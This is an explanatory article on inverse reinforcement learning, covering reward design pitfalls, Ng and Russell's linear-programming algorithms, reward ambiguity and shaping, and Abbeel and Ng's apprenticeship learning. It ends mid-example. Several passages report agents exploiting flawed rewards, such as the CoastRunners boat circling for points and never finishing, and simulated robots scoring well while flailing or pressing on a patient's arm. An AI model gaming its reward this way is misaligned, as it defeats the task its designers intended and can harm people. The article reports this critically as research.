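# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Learning Rewards from Demonstrations, and What It Costs

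## Why reward functions are hard to write, and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a decision-maker, usually an expert, is trying to achieve from a record of its decisions. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, so that the recorded decisions come out as good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function before it can start, and people are bad at writing one, which is the main reason researchers in robotics and machine learning took up the inverse problem. Most early IRL algorithms took a lot of computation because they tried a reward function, solved a whole reinforcement learning problem to find the behaviour it implied, adjusted the function, and started over.

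### Reinforcement learning, with a car on a motorway

The introduction to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car joining a busy motorway from a slip road. The car's *state* at each moment is its own position and speed and those of the cars around it. Its *actions* are things like accelerating, braking, holding its speed or changing lane. The *dynamics* are the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each possible next state $s'$. These are probabilities because the driver behind may or may not make room. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores each state and action (a *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed), and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than early ones. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a *Markov decision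 process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters must be part of the state.

A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state; for the car, it is a complete way of driving. The *value* of a policy from a starting state is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots\,\big],\qquad s_0=s$$

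If the car makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a collision ten seconds away carries about 37 per cent of the weight of a collision now, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$.

The *forward problem* is to find a good policy for a given reward function. If the dynamics are known and the states are few enough to list, a program can solve it with Bellman's equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

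$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The program starts from any guess at $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the result as the new $V$, and repeats until the values converge. When the dynamics are unknown, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to find a policy by trial and error. It acts in a simulator or in the world and adjusts its policy based on the rewards it collects.

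All of this takes $r$ as given. Arora and Doshi sketch a hand-written reward for the merge that gives +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 for one that drives them apart. This covers matching the traffic's speed, which is one aspect of a good merge, but it ignores gaps. A car that matches speeds perfectly but merges half a metre in front of a lorry still gets the full reward. If the designer adds a term for the gap, they must also decide how many points a metre of gap is worth relative to a kilometre per hour of speed difference.

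### Putting numbers on a crash

Driving has many such terms. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. All of them have to end up on a single scale, and small-looking choices on that scale have large consequences. (The same trouble with trade-offs in driving was the motivation that Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave for their 2004 algorithm.)

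Knox and colleagues check the weights with a test borrowed from utility theory. They compare a car that stays parked, a car that completes its trip, and a car that crashes halfway, and ask how often a car can crash before its average score falls to that of the parked car. Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −50. A policy that completes its trips with probability $p$ then averages $100p-50(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=1/3$. At that point the car crashes twice for every completed trip, or once every 10 km, yet scores the same as a parked car, even though a penalty of −50 does not look reckless. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to set the crash score at about −10 million.

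Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely, and could compute the test's scores for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the trip with the crash higher than staying parked. Even by the standard of the strictest reward function, a car could crash at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable.

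These figures are rough. One of the nine papers dealt with a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. Some leniency may also be justified, because if the penalty for collisions is too large, a learner that still drives badly may settle on never moving, and then it learns nothing further. Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward is part of the task's definition and should stay fixed. A designer who wants leniency early in training can add it as a separate, temporary term and raise the penalty to its full weight as the driving improves. Of the papers they examined closely, eight mixed hints into the reward, and none of those eight described which part was the hint and which was the goal.

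Of the 19 publications, 13 used such hints, known as *reward shaping*, to reward some behaviour that usually goes with good driving, like keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the racing-game paper, the researchers reported that their cars missed the best racing line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

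### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Practitioners mostly arrive at these numbers by guessing, training a policy, looking at the result and changing something. Eight of the research teams behind the driving papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had tuned weights or swapped terms by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning more broadly, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

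Booth and colleagues then gave 30 participants, mostly doctoral students at American research universities, an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world by setting its rewards. Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent should spend as many time steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the algorithms on offer.

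Even so, 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some grid layouts. One of them gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. These values are a nearly sensible ranking of how pleasant the four states are, but rewards accumulate. The agent gets 0.3 at every step when it is hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever. In the transcripts, Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants talked about how good each state was by itself, and only about 30 per cent mentioned that the algorithm adds up the rewards.

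The errors also depended on where the food was, with 83 per cent of the submitted rewards correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had described this failure in general terms. A designer writes a reward that works in the training situations they have in mind, and then the agent meets a situation they never pictured. The paper proposed treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations it was written for.

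Trial and error also overfits the reward to the learning algorithm being used. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better under some standard algorithm. Separately, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). These results come from one toy task, and seven of the "experts" were advanced undergraduates. Still, people who struggled to choose four numbers for a small grid seem unlikely to do better with the dozens needed for motorway driving.

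### What optimisation does with an omission

Learners optimise their reward function closely, so a flawed one can do harm. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an agent is indifferent to anything its reward function leaves out, and that these things are easy to forget because the world as people keep it already satisfies them. For example, a designer is unlikely to think of writing "do not drive through the flower bed" while the flower bed is intact.

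In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

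Ten years later the same thing happens with better tools. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the result. The researchers scored the trained robots with each benchmark's own human-written reward functions. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the robots flailed forward and raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable scores. In a simulated care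 task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Two of the paper's authors were the only people who rated the behaviour, so its finer comparisons deserve little weight. But judging the hopping robot doesn't require a panel. Specialists wrote these benchmark rewards for other specialists and had every reason to get them right.

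### The problem turned round

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the inverse problem in a short paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if one is available. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. For the motorway example, measurements of behaviour already exist. Arora and Doshi mention a public dataset of the paths that real cars took on American freeway ramps.

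Russell had two uses in mind, and Ng and Russell (2000) kept both in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The first is scientific. A biologist modeling a foraging bee or a psychologist modeling a person cannot look up the subject's reward function and has no good way to specify it in advance, so they have to infer it from data. The second is engineering. Engineers can record a skilled performer, infer the reward, and train a machine on it.

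An engineer could skip the reward and copy the expert's actions directly. This method, *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. It needs no trial runs, but small errors can carry the learner into states the expert never visited. Russell's argument for learning the reward instead, as Arora and Doshi report it, is that a reward survives changes that ruin a policy. If the road turns wet, the dynamics change, and the old mapping from states to pedal movements may be useless. The driver still cares about the same things, so solving the forward problem again with the new dynamics gives a new policy.

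*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) briefly describes the proposal's weaknesses. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, since many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, explain the same actions. Basic IRL also assumes that people show what they want by doing it themselves, although telling is often far easier. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, whereas demonstrating it would mean getting up and making it for several days while the machine observed.

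Researchers in other fields had asked similar questions before Russell. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* asked which cost functions would make a given control rule optimal. Engineers call this *inverse optimal control*, and many authors now use that name and IRL interchangeably. In economics, John Rust published a study in 1987 of the man who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used the maintenance records to infer the costs that would make those decisions reasonable, a method economists call *structural estimation*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how close the literatures on structural estimation and IRL are. Rust assumed that the decision-maker sees some influences on each choice that the observer does not. Under his assumptions about those influences,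 the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, a formula that machine learning researchers later derived in a different way. Economists also had a reason for inferring preferences that was similar to Russell's argument about wet roads. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour gives no direct guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how the same people would act under other taxes.

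### The inner loop and three kinds of cost

Rust's method already had the structure that made early IRL computationally demanding. To test a guess at the reward, the computer must solve the forward problem to find the behaviour that the guess implies. It then compares this behaviour with the recorded behaviour, revises the guess and solves the forward problem again. The repeated solving is the *inner loop*, and the search over reward functions is the outer loop. Tuning a reward by hand has the same structure, except that a person revises the guess.

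Three separate costs come out of this, and an algorithm can be cheap in one and ruinous in another.

**Demonstrations** are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. Collecting them for motorway driving takes almost no extra effort, because cameras already record traffic. For a robot arm, someone has to steer it through the task repeatedly.

**Environment steps** are the actions that the learner takes while training, in a simulator or in the world. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of a search over written rewards that runs for five rounds, with ten candidate rewards per round and a million training steps per candidate, or 50 million steps in all. That is routine in a simulator. On a real motorway, at ten decisions a second, it would take 58 days of continuous driving, much of it before the car had learned to drive.

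**Computing time** is the time spent on arithmetic, and it can grow very quickly even when the learner takes no steps. According to Rawat and Rust, one pass over all states with Bellman's equation takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. If the merging car is described by five quantities with 20 possible values each, there are 3.2 million states. With four actions, one pass takes about 41 trillion operations, unless most transitions are impossible and the program can skip them. A sixth such quantity multiplies that by 400. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, each pass is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by one per cent, so cutting the error a hundredfold can take about 460 passes for a single guess at the reward.

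## The first algorithms and the ambiguity of rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, formalized Russell's proposal. Its first algorithm assumes unusually favorable conditions. The states are few enough to list, and the observer knows both the dynamics and what the expert would do in every state, including states the expert hardly ever visits. Ng and Russell could therefore write down every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal, with no inner loop to solve forward problems, but far too many reward functions meet that condition.

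### The condition for optimality

Suppose there are $N$ states and the reward depends only on the state, so that $R$ is a column of $N$ numbers. Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$. (It may be braking in one state and accelerating in another, but relabelling the actions changes nothing.) For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $N \times N$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $a$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$. The value of the expert's policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

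$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1, and it equals $I+\gamma P_{a_1}+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2+\dots$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is therefore the discounted number of visits to state $j$ by an expert starting in state $i$. Multiplying by $R$ adds up the rewards over those visits.

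Now let the expert deviate once, taking some other action $a$ and then going back to the usual policy. The deviation is worth $R+\gamma P_aV$, and sticking to the policy is worth $R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$. By Bellman's equation, a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation of this kind is an improvement in any state. The $R$ and the $\gamma$ cancel, which leaves $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$, and substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's theorem:

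$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The inequality must hold in every row, so $k$ actions give $N(k-1)$ linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. We can compute everything to the left of $R$ from the dynamics and the policy.

A world with two states is small enough to do by hand. One action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, whichever state the expert is in. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then

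$$P_{a_1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{a_2}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-0.9P_{a_1})^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

An expert who starts in state 1 spends one step there and a discounted total of nine steps in state 2, so $V_1=R_1+9R_2$. Starting in state 2 gives $V_2=10R_2$. Both rows of the theorem reduce to $V_2\ge V_1$, which simplifies to $R_2\ge R_1$.

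So an observer who knows the dynamics and the policy perfectly learns only that the expert likes state 2 at least as much as state 1. The rewards (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−500, −499) all satisfy this condition. So does (0, 0), under which the expert has no preference and happens to move. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one makes the inequality strict and rules out (0, 0). But Skanda Vaidyanath, in a review of the paper titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this barely helps, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero, such as (0, 0.000001), still qualify.

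### Picking one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with two rules of thumb. A good reward should make the expert's action clearly better than the next-best one, and other things being equal it should be small. Together with the theorem, these give an optimisation problem:

$$\max_R\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\ne a_1}\Big\{\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big\}-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$$

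subject to the inequalities of the theorem and to $|R_i|\le R_{\max}$ for every state. $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$. The expression in braces is the margin by which the expert's action beats action $a$ in state $i$, apart from a factor of $\gamma$, and the minimum picks out the closest rival. $\lVert R\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalises them. This kind of penalty tends to push many rewards to exactly zero. The cap $R_{\max}$ is there because doubling every reward doubles every margin, so that without a cap the program could have no maximum.

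Adding one variable per state to represent the minimum, and rewriting the absolute values in a standard way, turns the problem into a linear program, which ordinary software solves reliably. A linear program is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. Most later IRL methods search for a local optimum and can reach different ones on different runs, which is a nuisance for, say, neuroscientists who build further experiments on the reward they have inferred from an animal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) revived the linear program for this reason in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

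In the two-state example with $R_{\max}=1$, the program maximises $2(R_2-R_1)-\lambda(|R_1|+|R_2|)$. For any $\lambda$ below 2, the solution is $R_1=-1$, $R_2=1$. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards drop to zero. Such a threshold exists in general, and Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for it. Ng and Russell advised setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

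The program returns (−1, 1) because that reward gives the largest margin, although nothing in the expert's behaviour suggests that state 1 is as bad as state 2 is good. The error is harmless here, since (−1, 1) is (0, 1) doubled and then lowered by 1, and neither change affects which policy is best in a task that never ends. In a larger problem, the candidate rewards can differ in ways that matter, and the program still relies on rules of thumb to choose between them.

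### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

Listing the states soon becomes impossible. For the merging car of the previous section, with its 3.2 million states, a full table $P_a$ would have about 10 trillion entries. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore describes the reward as a weighted sum of a limited number $d$ of features:

$$R(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

The designer chooses the features $\phi_i$, such as speed or distance to the car in front, and the program finds the weights $\alpha_i$, each between −1 and 1. The value of the expert's policy is a sum with the same weights, $V=\alpha_1V_1+\dots+\alpha_dV_d$, where $V_i$ is the value the policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the whole reward, so the problem remains linear in the weights.

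Infinitely many states give infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks only a large random sample of states. The chosen features may also be unable to express any nonzero reward that makes the expert exactly optimal, so Ng and Russell replaced the strict inequalities with a penalty that counts a margin $x$ as $x$ when it is positive and as $2x$ when it is negative. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that they chose the factor of 2 heuristically.

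The first two algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy. The third needs only recorded trajectories, a simulator and a method for finding the best policy for a given reward. For each feature, it adds up the discounted values along the expert's trajectories to estimate how much of that feature the expert accumulates. It does the same for a random policy, and a linear program then finds the feature weights that give the expert the largest advantage in reward over the random policy. The algorithm computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list of comparison policies, and looks for new weights under which the expert earns more reward than the policies on the list. It repeats these steps until the researcher is satisfied with the reward.

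In the two-state world, let the features be "in state 1" and "in state 2". The expert, starting in state 1, collects 1 of the first and 9 of the second. If the random policy never leaves state 1, it collects 10 and 0. The expert's reward then exceeds the random policy's by $-9\alpha_1+9\alpha_2$, which is largest at $\alpha_1=-1$ and $\alpha_2=1$. The best policy for these weights is the expert's own, so one round is enough. Harder tasks take many rounds, and each round requires solving a new forward problem, a computational burden that later algorithms kept. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

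### What the experiments recovered

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on three small problems. A programmer who publishes as Shaz-5 has since rebuilt all three in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first is a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The agent starts at the lower left and heads for the upper right, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. In the original results, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces, the recovered reward became simpler as $\lambda$ grew. In the rebuilt version, it came close to the true reward.

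In the second, the mountain car, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it gets there. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The algorithm could only express rewards that depended on position alone, using 26 bell-shaped features spaced along the track. Shaz-5 recovered a reward with the same general structure as the true one.

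The third problem is a continuous version of the grid, used for the trajectory algorithm. The agent moves 0.2 at a time, with some noise, inside a square of side 1, and earns a reward of 1 in a small square in one corner. Shaz-5 calls the rebuilt algorithm's solutions reasonable but doesn't quantify how good they are.

These tests suited the method because the true reward in both grids is zero nearly everywhere, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards favours that kind of solution. A driver who trades speed against comfort and safety at every moment would be a much harder case.

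Zhu and colleagues give firmer figures for the original linear program on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions, where 10 per cent of moves don't go as intended. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were proportional, and a random reward would score around 0). The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94 per cent of the squares. Since the constraints force the expert's action to be at least as good as any other, the mismatches are probably ties between equally good actions. Solving the program took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. Zhu and colleagues believe that other IRL algorithms generally need minutes on a grid of this size, but they did not time any for comparison.

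### Potential-based shaping

The two-state example hides part of the ambiguity, because it allows rewards only for being in a state. If the reward may also depend on the action or on the next state, many more candidates appear. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described an important family of them in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

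$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same, whatever $\Phi$ is. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second, after discounting, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, and so does every later pair, until all that is left is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR'_t=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR_t-\Phi(s_0)$$

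Every policy that starts in $s_0$ has its total shifted by the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

Suppose the expert's true reward in the two-state world is 0 for each step in state 1 and 1 for each step in state 2. If $\Phi(1)=0$ and $\Phi(2)=10$, the new reward is 9 for entering state 2, 0 for staying there, and −9 for leaving it. Both rewards lead to the same policy, so an observer can't tell whether the expert enjoys *being* in state 2 or only *arriving* there. The policy even has the same value from state 1, 9, under both rewards. The penalty for leaving is essential because without it an agent could collect 9 on every second step by moving in and out of state 2.

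A hint in this form cannot change which policy is best, so it is safe to add to a hand-written reward. It also means that the data cannot determine one free number per state when we try to infer a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a shaping term is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the MDP. When the dynamics are fixed, more changes preserve it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention an extreme member of this set in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, a reward that takes any positive value for whatever the expert does and zero for everything else. Such a reward can "explain" all possible behaviour, and it is no better than copying the expert's actions.

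The ambiguity undermines the main argument for learning a reward, which was that it would still be valid when the dynamics changed. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose an algorithm learns the entry bonus but attaches it to the *action* of moving, which is equivalent in the original world. If the door between the two states then jams, the agent stays where it is but receives 9 each time it pushes on the door, for a discounted total of 90. It has no reason to look for another route. Adversarial IRL was a later attempt to prevent this by modelling the shaping term separately.

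### When behaviour does determine the reward

An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but never by how much. An expert with some randomness reveals more. Cao and colleagues assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, with weight $\tau$. The probability of an action is then proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows. This is the same formula that Rust had derived for the replacement of bus engines. It lets an observer convert frequencies into differences in value:

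$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

With $\tau=1$, an expert who picks one action 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent values the first about 1 unit more than the second.

Even so, the reward is not settled. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ on the states, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

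$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The terms in $v$ are a shaping term, with $-v$ as the potential, averaged over the possible next states. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ remain free. The two-state world has four rewards, two observations and two free numbers. One free number is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless. The other is the difference between a reward for being in state 2 and a reward for arriving there.

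The two explanations are indistinguishable at $\gamma=0.9$, but a second expert with the same reward and a different discount factor can tell them apart. An expert's eagerness to move to state 2 depends on how much it loses by moving one step later, leaving aside any later slips. If the reward is 1 for each step in state 2, the loss is 0.9 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5 when $\gamma=0.5$, so the less patient expert is less eager to move. With the entry bonus of 9, the loss is 0.9 when $\gamma=0.9$ but 4.5 when $\gamma=0.5$, so the less patient expert is much more eager.

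Cao and colleagues prove in general that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant. Each expert adds $n$ unknown values, but the same $nk$ rewards must fit both experts, which usually gives enough equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and to pairs that differ in both discount factor and dynamics. Different dynamics are easier to arrange in practice. Observing the same driver on dry and icy roads would be a reasonable attempt, whereas few people know their own discount factor, and an observer is even less likely to know it.

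An observer who can choose the expert's circumstances can narrow down the reward even further. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes superficial ambiguity, which comes from different ways of writing the same reward, from ambiguity that remains because the observer has not seen the expert in the right situations. If the observer can place the expert in any environment, on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments are enough to identify a reward over $d$ states to within an error of $\epsilon$. Doubling the number of states therefore adds only a fixed number of environments. For observers with less freedom, the paper gives a greedy method that picks each environment to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. Russell's 1998 proposal had asked for measurements "in a variety of circumstances", and these results show how much that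 variety helps to identify the reward.

They also require knowledge that observers rarely have. Cao and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the discount factor and $\tau$ are known exactly and that the policy is known in every state. If the assumed discount factor is wrong, the equations may still have a solution, but the error ends up in the reward. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still listed the multiplicity of rewards among the basic problems that economists and machine learning researchers share.

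### Keeping the whole set, or splitting the record

Some recent work keeps the whole set of candidate rewards, known as the *feasible set*, and delays choosing one. In the two-state world, this set contains every pair with $R_2\ge R_1$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds such a set from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. It proves that the set shrinks as demonstrators are added, and gives conditions under which the true reward can be recovered. Training a machine still requires picking one reward from the set, and the paper proposes strategies for doing so. It also describes a version for large problems that uses only recorded data, with tests on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

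The feasible set can also be too small to be useful. Zhu and colleagues consider a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Each time the snake reaches the reward, a new one appears in a random square. Because the snake may go left from a given square at one time and right at another, an algorithm that looks for one fixed reward over the whole record is likely to return zero everywhere. Ng and Russell anticipated this problem and, according to Vaidyanath's review, planned future work on rewards that are consistent only within a region. Zhu and colleagues cut the record wherever the target changes, require the snake to be optimal only among the states it visited in each piece, and infer a separate reward for each piece. They told the algorithm where to cut in their test, but an observer of a real animal would have to infer from its movements when its goal had changed.

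## Learning driving styles from two minutes of demonstration

If many reward functions explain the same behaviour, a learner may not need to find the right one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's reward function, even if the learner never identifies that function. They called this *apprenticeship learning*.

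Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down the weights they used in the trade-offs of motorway driving. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Like Ng and Russell, they left the choice of features to the designer and expected a learned reward to transfer better than copied actions. An earlier robot-arm method had rewarded staying close to the demonstrated path, but this would not work on a motorway because the traffic is different on every trip.

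### Feature expectations

Suppose the designer has chosen $k$ features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and writes them as a vector $\phi(s)$. The expert's unknown reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of the features that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

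This is a list of $k$ numbers, and the value of the policy is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Recorded trajectories give an estimate of the expert's list, $\mu_E$. Now suppose a policy's list lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then

$$\begin{aligned}|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|&=|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\\&\le\lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2\\&\le\epsilon\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The bound holds for any such weights, so a policy that matches the expert's totals does about as well as the expert under *every* reward of this form. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching as the practical reformulation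 of IRL.

Syed and Schapire pointed out a drawback of matching in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). The bound keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's in both directions, so the apprentice can't do much better than the expert, even when the expert performs badly.

### Guess, solve, compare

Like Ng and Russell's third algorithm, this one builds up a list of policies, but it has a precise stopping rule:

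1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the largest possible margin: $t=\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le1}\min_j\,w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$.
3. Stop if the margin $t$ is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, add the resulting policy to the list, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

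When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list scores no more than $\epsilon$ below the expert under any given allowed reward. That holds for the true reward too, but the algorithm doesn't identify which policy is good enough under it. A person can look through the policies and choose, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's. The mix never needs more than $k+1$ policies.

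Step 2 requires a solver for quadratic programs. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler *projection* version, which keeps track of one mixture and uses the difference between the expert's totals and the mixture's as the next weights. Take $\gamma=0.9$, so that a feature that is always present totals 10, and let the two features be "in the right lane" and "clear road ahead". The expert's totals are (4, 5) and those of an arbitrary first policy are (1, 1). The first weights are therefore (3, 4), and the distance to the expert is 5. Suppose the best policy for this reward collects (9, 5). It scores 47 to the expert's 32, because it spends far more time in the right lane. The algorithm then finds the point nearest to the expert on the line from (1, 1) to (9, 5):

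$$(1,1)+\frac{(8,4)\cdot(3,4)}{(8,4)\cdot(8,4)}\,(8,4)=(1,1)+\frac{40}{80}\,(8,4)=(5,3)$$

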